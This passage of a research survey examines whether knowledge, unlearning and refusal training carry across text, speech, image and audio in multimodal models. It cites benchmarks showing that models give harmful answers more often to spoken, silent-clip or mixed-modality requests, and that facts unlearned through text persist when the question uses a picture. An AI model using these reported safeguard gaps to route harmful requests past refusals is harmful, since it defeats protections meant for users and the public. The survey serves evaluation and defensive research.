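*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* gives some indication of how much knowledge a text model loses when developers turn it into a speech model. It tests models on about 1,000 unfinished factual statements. The small text model Qwen3-0.6B completed 46.8% of them correctly on the first try and 77.9% within five tries. A speech model built from it, which predicts each word in text before saying it, heard the statements and correctly completed 9.1% aloud on the first try and 22.4% within five. A larger version trained on more speech reached 16.8% and 37.9%. These drops include the effects of both hearing the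 prompt and speaking the answer. SpiritLM, an older model, heard the prompts whether it answered in writing or aloud, and its first-try accuracy was 15.1% in writing and 8.6% aloud.

Models whose speech training included no text did far worse. Llama-Mimi, which has 8 billion parameters and started from a text model, said the right answer within five tries for only 2.9% of the statements. Having facts in the original weights is evidently not enough to make them available in speech. This fits Sternberg and colleagues' finding that text can be decoded from inside some speech models, and that models with more decodable text recall spoken facts better.

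The most closely matched comparison of models with and without internal text comes from Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*. In September 2026 they trained versions of the same small model on the same recordings. One version processed only speech, one had an internal text stream that ran slightly ahead of its speech, and one processed only text. Each model continued prompts of about three seconds. The researchers transcribed the spoken continuations and used another language model to measure their perplexity:

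perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A lower value means the continuation reads more like plausible text. On everyday recordings, the speech-only model scored 186.5, the model with internal text 53.0, and the text-only model 30.2.

The model with internal text had an advantage because it received a transcript of the prompt, but it also did much better than the speech-only model when there was no prompt. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* also removes the transcript, and predicting text first still lowered perplexity from 151.7 to 58.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning the words in text.

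The sound itself did not improve in the same way. In Chou and colleagues' comparison, local patterns of speech sounds hardly changed, and the model with internal text was worse at keeping the speaker's voice (similarity of 0.41 against 0.47) and had slightly lower predicted sound quality. A tester therefore can't judge what a model knows by how natural it sounds. Perplexity doesn't measure knowledge either, because a fluent sentence can be false.

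### Voice products

The best commercial systems no longer show the small open models' weakness in spoken reasoning. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced its Big Bench Audio test in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, it reported a significant "speech reasoning gap" in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 92% on the text version. On the company's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, with both questions and answers in speech, StepAudio 3 Realtime now scores 99.7%, Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus 99.2% and Phonic 1 98.9%, while Moshi scores 4.4%.

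Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% at its minimal setting, 93.3% at medium and 96.6% at high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rises from 71.3% to 96.6%. Step-Audio-2-mini showed the opposite effect, perhaps because these products can finish more of their reasoning before they start to speak. A test at the minimal setting would greatly understate what they can say. However, the leaderboard measures reasoning, not whether the products can say aloud facts they were taught in text.

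Some voice products can also draw on another model's knowledge. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, passes more complex work to OpenAI's other models and speaks the result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the voice models alone could not plausibly reach the company's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. When they delegate, OpenAI relies on the other model's safeguards and on checks of the inputs and outputs during the call. A test of the voice model alone would therefore miss much of what a user could get it to say. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, describes similar delegation for outside developers, so testers need to record which models and tools each product uses.

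Different products also fail at different stages. In user feedback collected by Scale Labs, almost all of Qwen 3 Omni's failures were in generating speech, while 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's were in understanding audio. A wrong spoken answer may therefore have different causes in different products.

### Testing speech with invented facts

None of these output studies teaches a model an invented fact in text and then tests whether the model can state it in speech. A developer could do this with the same knowledge injection used for pictures, then ask each question in both typed and spoken form, and get a written and a spoken answer to each form. Comparing written and spoken answers to the typed question would isolate the effect of speaking, and comparing written answers to the typed and spoken questions would isolate the effect of listening.

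For example, suppose a model has learned 100 invented facts and gives these numbers of correct answers:

| | Written answer | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed question** | 90 | 60 |
| **Spoken question** | 45 | 30 |

A test that uses only spoken questions would find 30 facts, although the model can say 60 aloud when the user types the questions. If the product accepts typed questions, 60 is the figure that matters for leakage. As with pictures, the tester should record the results for each fact separately, repeat the questions several times and also ask them of an untouched copy of the model.

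The invented answers should be ordinary words. Transcription software will probably recognise "thistle", but it may misspell a made-up surname, and the model's answer would then be marked wrong. A person should listen to a sample of the recordings, especially those marked wrong.

A transcript also can't show whether text knowledge has affected the voice. A model might read that an invented character always whispers, then whisper when it plays that character. The studies of spoken answers above measured whether the words were correct, so they don't cover this. Testing it would require a listener or an audio classifier to judge the voice, and a request that doesn't mention whispering.

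### Music, sound effects and video

There is very little evidence on whether knowledge learned from text comes out in music or sound effects. No published controlled experiment appears to have taught a model a fact in text and then tested whether the model expresses it in non-speech sound.

The closest evidence for music concerns memorised songs. Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) found in *Bob's Confetti* that sound patterns in lyrics can make music generators reproduce songs they have memorised, and can make the video model Veo 3 produce visuals matching the original music videos. A filter that compares spelling would miss this because the model's link to the song depends on how the words sound. Checking the finished music and video against known works is a more direct safeguard, since the copied material appears there.

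This is a gap in a per-modality filter, but it is weak evidence that text knowledge reaches music. The generators had probably learned the songs from recordings paired with lyrics, so the text may only have retrieved audio they had already memorised. The video result comes from a single model and also concerns memorised works.

Tests of sound effects mostly measure whether a model follows a description. The prompts in *TTA-Bench* (2025) name the sounds, such as running water and clicking taps for a bathroom. *CoTTAGE* (2026), a system for judging generated audio, checks whether a clip matches its written description. In one example, the description includes ducks, wind and splashes, but the clip contains only the ducks. This failure to follow instructions doesn't depend on any fact missing from the prompt.

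*AudioStory* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing this, because its training examples include written reasoning that breaks a story into separate sound events. A model trained this way might add a sound the user never named. But the examples come from existing videos, so the generator may have learned the associations from recordings rather than text.

A controlled test would be fairly simple. The tester could write about an invented town whose clock always strikes seven at noon, train the language part of the model on that text, and ask the model for a recording of the town square at noon without mentioning the number of strikes. A listener or a simple program could count them. The test should also include other towns with different numbers, and it needs the same controls as the picture tests, which are an untrained copy of the model and a request that includes the number. For music,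 the invented fact could be that a country's anthem is always an accordion solo.

The same towns could be used to test video. The soundtrack would include the number of strikes, and the picture would show another invented fact, such as the colour of the clock tower. The tester should score sound and picture separately, since a model may get only one right. A transcript of either recording would leave out the seven strikes because they aren't speech, so a filter that checks only video frames and transcripts could not detect them.

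## Removing knowledge through one modality and checking the others

A developer who doesn't want a model to draw something can delete the relevant material before training, or remove the knowledge from the finished model through further training (unlearning). Both methods are often applied to only one modality, so knowledge that remains in another can still leak. For example, a filter may check captions but not pictures, and unlearning may use only written questions and answers.

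### Filtering pictures by their captions

Searching captions for a word takes much less computation than running an image classifier over billions of pictures. But a caption usually mentions only part of what a picture shows, so a filter that removes images with "carnation" in the caption will keep photographs of carnations captioned "flowers for Mum".

If N training pictures show carnations and a share r of their captions name the flower, the number left after filtering is

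N(1 − r)

Suppose a training set has 100,000 pictures of carnations, and a fraction r = 0.7 of them have captions containing the word "carnation". Deleting those pictures leaves 30,000. The developer can't estimate r from the deleted pictures, because their captions all contain the word. To estimate it, someone has to take a random sample of the whole training set, mark the pictures that show carnations, and count how many of their captions contain the word.

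The pictures that remain after filtering may also train the generator to draw carnations for prompts that don't name them. It might then fail when asked for a carnation but still draw one for the Mother's Day prompt.

Even a perfect filter on the training data may not prevent a model from generating what was filtered out. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, states that retraining on curated data is expensive and often ineffective because models can combine things they learned separately (compositionality). For example, a generator that has learned "blue" from skies and "carnation" from florists' catalogues may draw a blue carnation without having seen one.

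### Meta's experiment with rendered scenes

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Meta's researchers avoided the labelling problem by rendering their own pictures. They extended CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, so the software that made each scene recorded every object's colour, shape, size and position. They used the scenes to teach the model both to draw from a prompt and to understand pictures by writing captions and answering questions.

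In each run, the researchers removed one concept, such as yellow or "four or more objects", from the drawing data and kept it in the understanding data. The model was still shown yellow objects and trained to answer questions about them, but it was never trained to draw one. A baseline model had the concept in both kinds of data, and a control model had it in neither. For each concept, the researchers requested 100 pictures and checked them with a vision-language model.

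For colours and shapes, drawing accuracy fell to the level of the control model, which was never trained on the concept. For spatial relations, size and number of objects, it stayed above that level, so some of what the model had learned from looking at pictures carried over to drawing them. In the opposite direction, keeping a concept only in the drawing data helped slightly with counting and almost not at all with the other concepts.

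The researchers also tested how quickly a model could recover a missing colour or shape during 2,000 steps of further training. Models that had seen a colour only in the understanding data learned to draw it no faster than the control, so filtering the drawing data had left almost nothing useful for drawing that colour. For shapes, such models had at most a small advantage. But models that had practised drawing a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control, and their average accuracy during recovery was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Filtering only the understanding data can therefore leave knowledge that a model can recover with a little further training.

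One likely reason for the difference between concepts is that a model can draw five cubes by repeating an object it already draws, but it can't make yellow out of red and blue objects. If so, filtering only the drawing data might stop a model from drawing an unfamiliar object, but work less well on a new arrangement of familiar parts. Assembly diagrams are mostly such arrangements, so a developer should also filter the understanding data and still test the model's drawings.

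Toy scenes can't show how well this would work on web data. The researchers matched words in the text and checked the result against the renderer's records, which ordinary photographs don't have. They did this for every type of concept except spatial relations, so some unlabelled examples of a relation may have stayed in the drawing data. The control had the same gap, so the gap doesn't explain why the other model did better.

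The experiment also tested whether knowledge passes from understanding pictures to drawing them, which differs from learning a fact from text alone. A large model may have read thousands of descriptions of an object whose pictures were filtered out. With only 100 pictures per concept, two models that both score around 50% could differ by as much as 14 points by chance.

### What unlearning does to a model

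Once training is finished, deleting data has no effect unless the developer trains the model again, which is usually too expensive. Unlearning changes the existing weights instead. The developer prepares a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objective as a sum of two terms, one for each set. In its simplest form, training minimises

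J(θ) = −L(forget set) + λ · L(retain set)

where θ stands for the model's weights and λ sets how strongly to protect the retain set. L is the average loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the model gives "carnation" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if that probability falls to 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the forget set, while the second term keeps it low on the retain set.

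This method, gradient ascent, has no natural stopping point and can damage the whole model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates once an answer has become unlikely. Other methods train the model to refuse, say "I don't know" or give a different answer.

None of these methods necessarily erases anything. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without specific data. By that standard, much of the research measures suppression, since a model that stops giving an answer may still have the knowledge. The studies below compare a model's answers before and after training, but not with those of a model retrained without the material.

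### Removing facts through text or pictures

Testing whether removal carries over from one modality to another requires at least a two-by-two matrix, with the modality used for removal on one axis and the modality used for testing on the other. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) fills in such a matrix for real facts, using a benchmark called UNLINK-VL.

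The study covered 250 subjects, including people, landmarks and films, that the models could recognise by both name and picture. Each of the 11,906 test questions had two versions. For example, one asked where Taylor Swift was born, and the other showed her picture and asked where the person in it was born. The unlearning passages came in the same two forms, and the picture used for unlearning was never the one used in the test.

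The table shows the percentage of target questions that Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after NPO on all its weights, the combination that removed the most knowledge. Lower numbers mean more knowledge was removed.

| Removal data | Questions in text | Questions about a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text only | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Pictures with text | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Since the starting accuracies differ, the fairest comparison is the relative reduction:

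R = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Text-only unlearning reduced correct answers by 41% on text questions but by only 14% on picture questions. Image-text unlearning reduced them by 45% on picture questions and 26% on text questions. After text-only unlearning, for example, the model was asked where Taylor Swift was born and responded that it didn't know exactly. When the question used her picture instead of her name, it correctly answered "West Reading".

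The asymmetry appeared with all four unlearning methods, whether the researchers trained all the weights or only a small set of added ones. On average, the relative reduction from text-only unlearning shrank by 21.2 percentage points when the test switched to pictures, while the reduction from image-text unlearning shrank by 12.2 points when the test switched to text. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

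For text questions, however, text-only unlearning removed more than image-text unlearning. A developer limited to one kind of data would still do better overall with image-text examples, since the two reductions average 36%, against 28% for text-only examples. Using both is the obvious choice, but Liu and colleagues trained separate versions for each kind of data, so their results don't show how well a combination would work.

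Even in the best result, the model still answered 45% of the target questions correctly, and 54% when the researchers reworded them. The model was supposed to keep its knowledge of related subjects, but its accuracy on picture questions about them fell from 80.8% to 66.1%.

### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

Wen and colleagues knew whether their model had first learned the names of its 100 invented people from photographs or from written descriptions. To make it unlearn the names, they trained it further on either photographs or descriptions of the same people, paired with different names. They had first tried gradient ascent but found it hard to tune and too damaging to the model.

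When unlearning used the same modality as the original lessons, accuracy fell by a similar proportion on photographs and descriptions. When it used the other modality, the model kept more of what it had originally learned. A model taught from photographs and then retrained on descriptions lost the ability to name people from descriptions but kept most of its ability to name them from photographs. A model taught from descriptions and then retrained on photographs showed the opposite pattern, though less strongly.

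A developer can rarely use this directly, because a large model has usually been trained on both text and pictures of a well-known subject. It also seems to conflict with UNLINK-VL. Models probably learn a singer's birthplace mainly from text, so text-only unlearning should have worked for picture questions too, but it mostly didn't. This may be partly because a picture question in UNLINK-VL requires recognising the person and then recalling the fact, whereas questions about the invented people required only a name. Another possible reason is that the invented names were added recently, and recently added knowledge is easier to remove.

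### Removing harmful behaviour

The results are quite different when the aim is to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Balaji, Ren and colleagues tested this in *One Modality to Forget Them All* (July 2026), using three models that accept text and images and answer in text. Their training combined gradient ascent on harmful answers, a term that rewarded a fixed refusal, and a term that kept ordinary answers close to those of the original model. They trained one version of each model on 1,500 harmful text examples and another on 1,500 examples that included images.

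After text unlearning, all three models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests in image form. Image unlearning worked well on images but carried over unevenly to 72 text requests. The table shows the percentage of those requests that each model didn't refuse, and the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 4, an automatic safety classifier, marked as unsafe.

| Model | Not refused, before | Not refused, after | Marked unsafe, before | Marked unsafe, after |
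|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6 | 40.3 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2 | 3.1 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| IDEFICS | 100.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 9.7 |

The first measure can overstate the failure rate because it counts any answer without a recognisable refusal as a failure, even if it's gibberish. Llama Guard's figures are too low, since it missed about three quarters of the answers that human annotators judged unsafe after unlearning. The true rates probably lie between the two.

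Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one connects pictures to its language part. InstructBLIP compresses every picture into 32 learned queries, which ties the modalities closely together, while LLaVA places converted image features alongside the text. This explanation is a reasonable guess, since it rests on only three models that also differ in other ways. The researchers got better evidence by training different components separately. Image unlearning carried over to text requests only when it changed the language part, and changing only the image encoder or only the connection between the two had no effect on them.

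The researchers also developed a method that finds the parts of the network with the most influence on the other modality and restricts unlearning to them. In LLaVA, it cut the share of answers that Llama Guard marked unsafe from 13.9% to 1.4%, or from 10 answers to 1. But the share of answers without a refusal rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, so the evidence of improvement comes largely from Llama Guard, which misses many unsafe answers. The strong transfer from text to images is also fragile, because much of the removed behaviour returned when the researchers used a wider variety of image requests.

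Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, asked which form of forget data works best when the final test includes pictures. They made text versions of unsafe image requests by replacing each image with a written description. They then unlearned with 68 mixtures of forget data and measured how often LLaVA-1.5 refused or gave an irrelevant answer, both to unsafe requests, where a higher rate is better, and to harmless ones.

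| Forget examples | Unsafe requests refused or missed (%) | Harmless requests refused or missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 image-text | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| 500 image-text and 500 text | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 text | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| 500 image-text and 1,000 text | 97.5 | 35.1 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that mixtures with a lot of text work best and that pure text is weaker. But the best-performing mixture had 1,500 examples, while the pure text set had 1,000. Among the three sets with 1,000 examples, results improved as the share of text rose, and pure text did best. The extra examples may explain much of the mixture's advantage.

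A second experiment gives better support for mixing. The researchers replaced half of the image-text examples with text versions, choosing the examples whose pixels most affected the training loss. The model then refused or missed 97.6% of unsafe requests. This selection scored 0.847 on a combined measure of unlearning and usefulness, compared with 0.581 for a random half, so the choice of examples to convert may matter as much as the number converted.

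Another dataset in the same study shows that a very low score isn't always a sign of forgetting. The model had to sort pandemic-related memes into three levels of harmfulness, and after unlearning with a balanced mixture, its accuracy on the forget set was 0.7%. A model that had forgotten the answers would guess and usually get some right. An accuracy near zero suggests that the model was either avoiding the right answer, which requires some information about it, or no longer giving a valid one. Yoon and colleagues warn more generally that lower scores aren't always better.

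### Why facts and behaviour give different results

UNLINK-VL seems to favour image-text data, while the two behaviour studies seem to favour text. Part of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the effect survived when the test changed modality. Yao and colleagues always tested on requests with images, and looked for the training mixture that gave the best result. A method can lose much of its effect in another modality and still work well in the one it was trained on.

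The target of removal probably explains much of the rest. A model can recall someone's birthplace from their name or their face. Text-only unlearning weakens recall from the name but doesn't train the model to withhold the birthplace when it sees the face. Complying with harmful requests is a broader behavior, and the language part produces it whether the request arrives as text or as an image, so changing it through text can affect both kinds of request. This fits the finding that only changes to the language part carried over.

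Refusals don't seem to explain the difference. One of the UNLINK-VL methods also trained the model to say "I don't know", and it had the same problem. When all weights were trained, it cut correct answers by 38% on text questions but only 12% on picture questions. But the fact and behaviour studies used different models, data and measures, so the explanation remains untested. A direct test would remove a set of facts and a harmful behaviour from the same model, with the same method, through each modality in turn.

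A developer dealing with dangerous knowledge may want a model both to refuse to explain a harmful process and to lose the facts needed to carry it out. Text-heavy unlearning is a sensible start for the refusal, but removing the facts requires examples in every modality a user might use to ask for them. Yao and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion mainly to targets that are easy to express in language, and expect objects, styles and identities to need more visual training.

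### Three weaknesses in the evidence

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark called GEMMU and criticized earlier unlearning tests. It argued that many test a model on the same examples used for unlearning, many remove facts that the researchers had only just added to the model, and many use the same training settings for every method, although each method may need its own.

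The studies above mostly avoid the first problem. UNLINK-VL and the invented-people experiment tested on new pictures, and the two behaviour studies tested on separate requests. But UNLINK-VL had only one test picture per subject, which is weak evidence because Chew and colleagues found that image-text unlearning generalised to new examples much less well than text-only unlearning.

The second criticism applies most strongly to Wen and colleagues, whose invented people had all been added recently. In GEMMU, recently added knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the forget data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. Unlearning that carries over well for invented people may therefore work less well for real people. UNLINK-VL is a better guide to removing real knowledge because it used facts the models already had.

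The third problem may affect comparisons between modalities as well as between methods. In GEMMU, the method RMU clearly beat KL Min at one learning rate and lost by a wide margin at a rate five times higher. Liu and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method and model, but they don't report choosing one for each modality, so the settings may have suited one kind of data better. Balaji and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps throughout. The size of the asymmetry is therefore uncertain, although its direction was the same across all the UNLINK-VL methods.

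GEMMU also shows why testing in one modality can mislead. After Chew and colleagues used RMU on Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on multiple-choice picture questions about the target subjects fell from 88.8% to 2.5%, but its accuracy on text questions barely changed, from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model still had the facts but no longer connected them with the pictures. An auditor who tested only with pictures would have called the removal a success.

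Another method, GADiff, sharply lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, but it also lowered accuracy on picture questions about subjects the model was supposed to keep, from 86.7% to 56.7%. None of the nine methods removed the target knowledge thoroughly without substantial damage elsewhere.

### Pictures and speech after text unlearning

All the unlearning results so far concern written answers. The models could take images as input but couldn't generate images or speech. For a product that generates images and sound, the matrix needs at least two more columns, and none of these studies has data for them.

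Researchers test the pictures that text-to-image models generate after unlearning. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a typical rule, that a recognition model should no longer find the removed concept in a picture generated from any prompt containing it. Some methods in *eval-unlearn* change the text encoder, which comes closer to removing knowledge on the text side. But these tests check whether an image generator has stopped drawing a concept. They don't cover removing a fact from a language model through written questions and then checking what the attached generator draws.

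The rule also leaves gaps. It covers only prompts that contain the concept, so a test based on the word "carnation" may omit the Mother's Day prompt. A damaged picture would also pass the test.

The situation is similar for audio. According to Sarwar and colleagues, unlearning methods for audio and music can make a speaker's voice harder to identify, suppress memorised transcripts or remove licensed content. These methods deal with what an audio model learned and produces as audio, and don't show whether a model would still give a fact in a spoken answer after it was removed through text.

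Removing a fact from a model's text answers may not remove it from the model's pictures. In the UniKE experiments, changing a fact in the text answers usually didn't change the pictures. Text unlearning could even produce modal aphasia by accident, and the unlearning would look successful in a text-only test.

A developer can test this with invented facts. The developer would first teach the model, through both text and pictures, that an invented town's flower is the thistle, then confirm that the model can write, draw and say the answer. After using text alone to make the model unlearn the fact, the developer would ask for all three again, with the same precautions and untouched copy as in the earlier tests. In this test, the untouched copy also comes close to the retrained model that Yoon and colleagues want as a reference, with almost no extra work.

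The same test should include facts about other towns that the model is supposed to keep, because a model that can no longer draw any flower has lost more than the fact the developer meant to remove. The developer should then repeat the removal with image-text examples, and again with both kinds of examples together.

Recently added facts are easier to remove than old ones, so a failure in this test is more informative than a success. If thistles still appear in the pictures after text unlearning, the developer should expect older knowledge to remain too. If they disappear, the developer still has to repeat the test with harmless facts from the model's original training, such as the link between carnations and Mother's Day.

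## Checking whether refusal training carries over to other modalities

A developer who leaves dangerous knowledge in a model can still train it to refuse requests for that knowledge. The training examples are usually written, though some add a picture to the request. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu et al., 2026) reports finding no other kinds of safety training data available. But people can also speak a request or photograph it, and they can ask for a picture or a recording in reply. Changes to the form of the request and the form of the answer need separate tests, because a model might still refuse after one change but not the other.

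### Matching the requests

To test the request side, an evaluator presents each harmful request in several forms, such as typed, read aloud, printed in a picture, or split between a picture and a typed question. Everything else should stay the same. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a single neutral voice for all the requests in its safety test, so that accent and emotion couldn't explain any difference. The evaluator also needs harmless requests in the same forms, because otherwise a model that refuses every spoken request would get a perfect score.

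Whether text refusals carry over to speech depends partly on how the product handles audio. Some products transcribe the audio first and pass the transcript to a text model, so text refusals apply to speech automatically, except where the transcription is wrong. The harder cases are models that work on the audio itself.

The evaluator then has to check that the model understood each request. A model that mishears a dangerous question may give a harmless answer to a different one, which looks like safety in the results. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in each form, and gives harmful answers only to requests it has understood:

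| Form | Understood | Harmful answers | Share of all requests | Share of understood requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 95 | 19 | 19% | 20% |
| Spoken | 50 | 15 | 15% | 30% |

Among requests the model understood, speech is 50% more dangerous than text, although it seems safer when all requests are counted. If the developer later improves only the model's ability to understand speech, harmful answers to spoken requests could double.

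Pan and colleagues build this correction into their two main measures:

conditional harm rate = (understood and answered harmfully) / (understood)

conditional refusal rate = (understood and refused) / (understood)

The model answers a separate, harmless question about what it perceives in the input, as a check on whether it understood the request. Five language models compare its description with the original text and vote, and people settle 3–2 splits. On a sample of 500 responses, the vote matched the human majority 94.2% of the time on understanding and 89.6% on harm.

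The correction isn't perfect. The spoken requests a model understands may be the simpler ones, so the fairest comparison uses only requests it understood in every form. A model may also describe a detail of an input correctly when asked, but overlook it when answering the real request.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, handle the problem by putting answers that are safe only because the model misunderstood into a separate category, "safe by accident". OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the best overall result of their eight models, with 1.1% of its answers unsafe, 3.2% borderline and 9.9% safe by accident. Leaving out the accidentally safe answers raises its rate of unsafe or borderline answers from 4.3% to about 4.8%, which is still the lowest of the eight. In the invented example above, by contrast, leaving them out reverses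 the conclusion.

### Safety training on one combination of inputs

Pan and colleagues converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, from plain text to a video with a spoken soundtrack and a typed question. All eleven models they tested became less safe as the inputs combined more modalities. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 17.6% of the requests it understood when they used one modality, and to 60.2% when they combined sound, text and pictures or video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

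The researchers then gave separate copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6 further safety training, using two text-only datasets and two that paired images with text. In these tests, the picture showed the harmful phrase as printed words and a synthetic voice read it aloud. The table gives the conditional harm rate as a percentage.

| Safety training | Text | Image and text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text |
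|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Training on HH-Harmless cut harmful answers by 63% on typed requests but by only 35% on requests that included a picture. Training on VLGuard cut them by 78% on image-text requests and by 59% when audio was added. Pan and colleagues also calculated how much of the gap to a perfect safety score each dataset closed, and every dataset did best on the combination of modalities it contained.

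Image-text training, however, made the model about as safe on typed requests as text-only training did, and safer on spoken requests, which neither kind of training included. For this model, a developer who can use only one dataset should choose the image-text one.

That advice may not hold for other models. The datasets also differ in content, and the researchers trained on VLGuard with ordinary fine-tuning but on the other three with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. In earlier unlearning experiments by Balaji and colleagues, text examples alone also worked well on image requests, at least until the images became more varied. The two studies used different models and methods, so it's hard to know which result would hold for a new model.

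An obvious remedy is to convert existing training examples into every form that users can send. Pan and colleagues did this with HH-Harmless and VLGuard, and trained a separate copy of the model on each converted version. Training on data in the same form as the requests worked slightly better than training on the original data. But with the same number of examples, the benefit was smallest for requests that combined image, audio and text, even when the training data combined all three.

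Training on each of the four original datasets lowered the model's score on a general test of multimodal ability by between one and two and a half points. That test doesn't measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

### Speech gives conflicting results

The most reassuring evidence comes from *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), which presented the same requests as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied voices and some background noise, in English and Chinese. When nobody was trying to trick the models, they refused plainly harmful requests almost as often in speech as in text. GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 82.5% on English text, but refused 92.1% on clean speech.

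Mishearing probably doesn't explain these figures. A confused model may give few harmful answers, but to refuse, it normally has to detect something wrong with the request. The researchers also discarded any synthetic clip in which transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong. The result therefore holds for clear speech, but could differ for mumbled speech or recordings with background noise.

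Privacy was the exception. In one test, the user includes a credential such as an account number in a request and asks the model to repeat, format, check or save it. The model is supposed to avoid restating the credential. These are the percentages of requests in which it restated it anyway:

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
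| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 81.2 | 74.9 | 75.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that text safeguards for credentials don't transfer reliably to speech, but only the two Gemini models protected credentials less well in speech than in text. The open models restated credentials most of the time in both, and slightly less often in speech, so they had little text protection to carry over. The harm is also milder than the word "leak" suggests, because the user has just supplied the credential.

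Even so, the Gemini result shows evaluators that a good result on one kind of refusal does not guarantee a good result on another. Gemini 3 Pro became better at refusing harmful requests in speech but much worse at protecting credentials. Gemini 3 Flash restated the credential in 88.8% of the clean English clips, although it recognised the sensitive content in 98.0% of them when asked directly, so mishearing was not the problem.

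Savoldi and colleagues found a less reassuring result with real voices. Their benchmark, RedVox, uses recordings from 26 volunteers in five European languages. In one condition, the harmful part of the request is spoken, followed by a short typed question. In another, the whole request is typed, and the model also receives a clip of silence or background noise. In a third, the model receives only the typed request.

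They fitted a regression that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer, where

odds = p / (1 − p)

and p is the probability of such an answer. Text-only requests had 0.38 times the odds of spoken ones. If a model gave bad answers to 20% of spoken requests, its odds would be 0.25, and the same model's odds on text would be 0.38 × 0.25 = 0.095, or a probability of about 9%.

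The choice of model mattered far more. With other conditions equal, the odds for Voxtral, an open model from Mistral, were about 29 times those for GPT-realtime-2. A company choosing between the two would improve safety much more by picking the safer model than by restricting users to text.

The spoken condition changes the modality but also splits the request into two parts. The silent clips avoid this problem because the typed words were identical to the text-only version, yet the odds of a bad answer in the regression were still about 1.7 times as high (0.66 / 0.38). A silent clip can't make a request harder to understand or more harmful, so its mere presence seems to weaken some models' refusals. Evaluators should therefore test typed requests both with and without a silent clip.

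The two benchmarks disagree less than they seem to. In RedVox, the jump from text to audio was especially large for Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, which *VoxSafeBench* did not include. Aloufi and colleagues tested Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio, and reported systematic differences in refusal between audio and text. Qwen3-Omni appears in both benchmarks, and in RedVox only one of the three kinds of non-speech clip made it less safe. Nearly a third of the RedVox requests also invite the model to agree with a stereotype, and those drew the most borderline answers. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the Gemini models were less fair when a question about two equally qualified candidates was spoken instead of written.

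Safety also varied by language across the RedVox models, with 5.1% of answers unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Each of those four also showed a larger increase than English in at least one of the audio conditions. A product that passes safety tests in English speech still needs testing in the other languages it supports.

### A safety signal that responds to words

The credentials test showed a model recognising sensitive content and then ignoring it. Wang and colleagues found the same thing with voices. They had a child's voice speak requests that are harmless from an adult, such as how to use a power drill. Qwen3-Omni could identify the child's voice in 90.0% of the clips when asked, but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. When the researchers added a written statement that the speaker was a child, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that took this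 into account rose from 39.5% to 85.0%.

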